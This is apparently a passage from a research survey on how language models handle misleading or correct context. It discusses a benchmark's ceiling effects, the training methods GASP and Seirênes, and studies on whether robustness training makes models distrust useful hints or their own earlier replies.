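The benchmark may understate how much accuracy models lose by distrusting their context, because strong models can answer most of its questions without help. If Gemini 3.1 Pro ignored all added context, it would score about 96.9% in every column. It would lose only 1.9 points with correct context, and its average would rise from 94.2% to 96.9%. But a model that ignored its context would usually be unable to answer questions about recent events or a company's private files.

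These results raise a concern about GASP and Seirênes. GASP's agent always continues from a corrupted passage, so training never rewards it for accepting a sound one from another source. Seirênes includes clean questions, but all of its hints are meant to mislead. Both methods raised accuracy on clean questions, which shows that the models can still solve problems alone, but neither study reports testing whether they would accept a correct hint.

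Zhang and colleagues suggest that training a model with helpful hints may make it more willing to trust what it is given. In their comparison, three models that other researchers had trained this way lost more accuracy to distracting text than the untrained model did, by between 0.04 and 0.73 points on average. Differences this small could easily be due to chance.

Lin and colleagues checked whether their model could still use its earlier replies. The user asked it to pick a random number and remember it, then at the end asked it to add that number to the answer. The number appeared only in the model's own reply. Accuracy was 82.5%, the same as without the extra task, so the training had not taught the model to disregard everything it had written. But the user had explicitly told it to use the number. A half-finished solution that may be wrong is harder to handle, because the model has to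 decide for itself how much to keep.

A model can learn to recover without getting worse at using help. The reinforcement learning that helped Li and Goyal's small models escape detours also made them 8.3 to 8.7 points better at building on a stronger model's correct reasoning. However, that training used only clean problems, so it never pushed the models to discount what they read.
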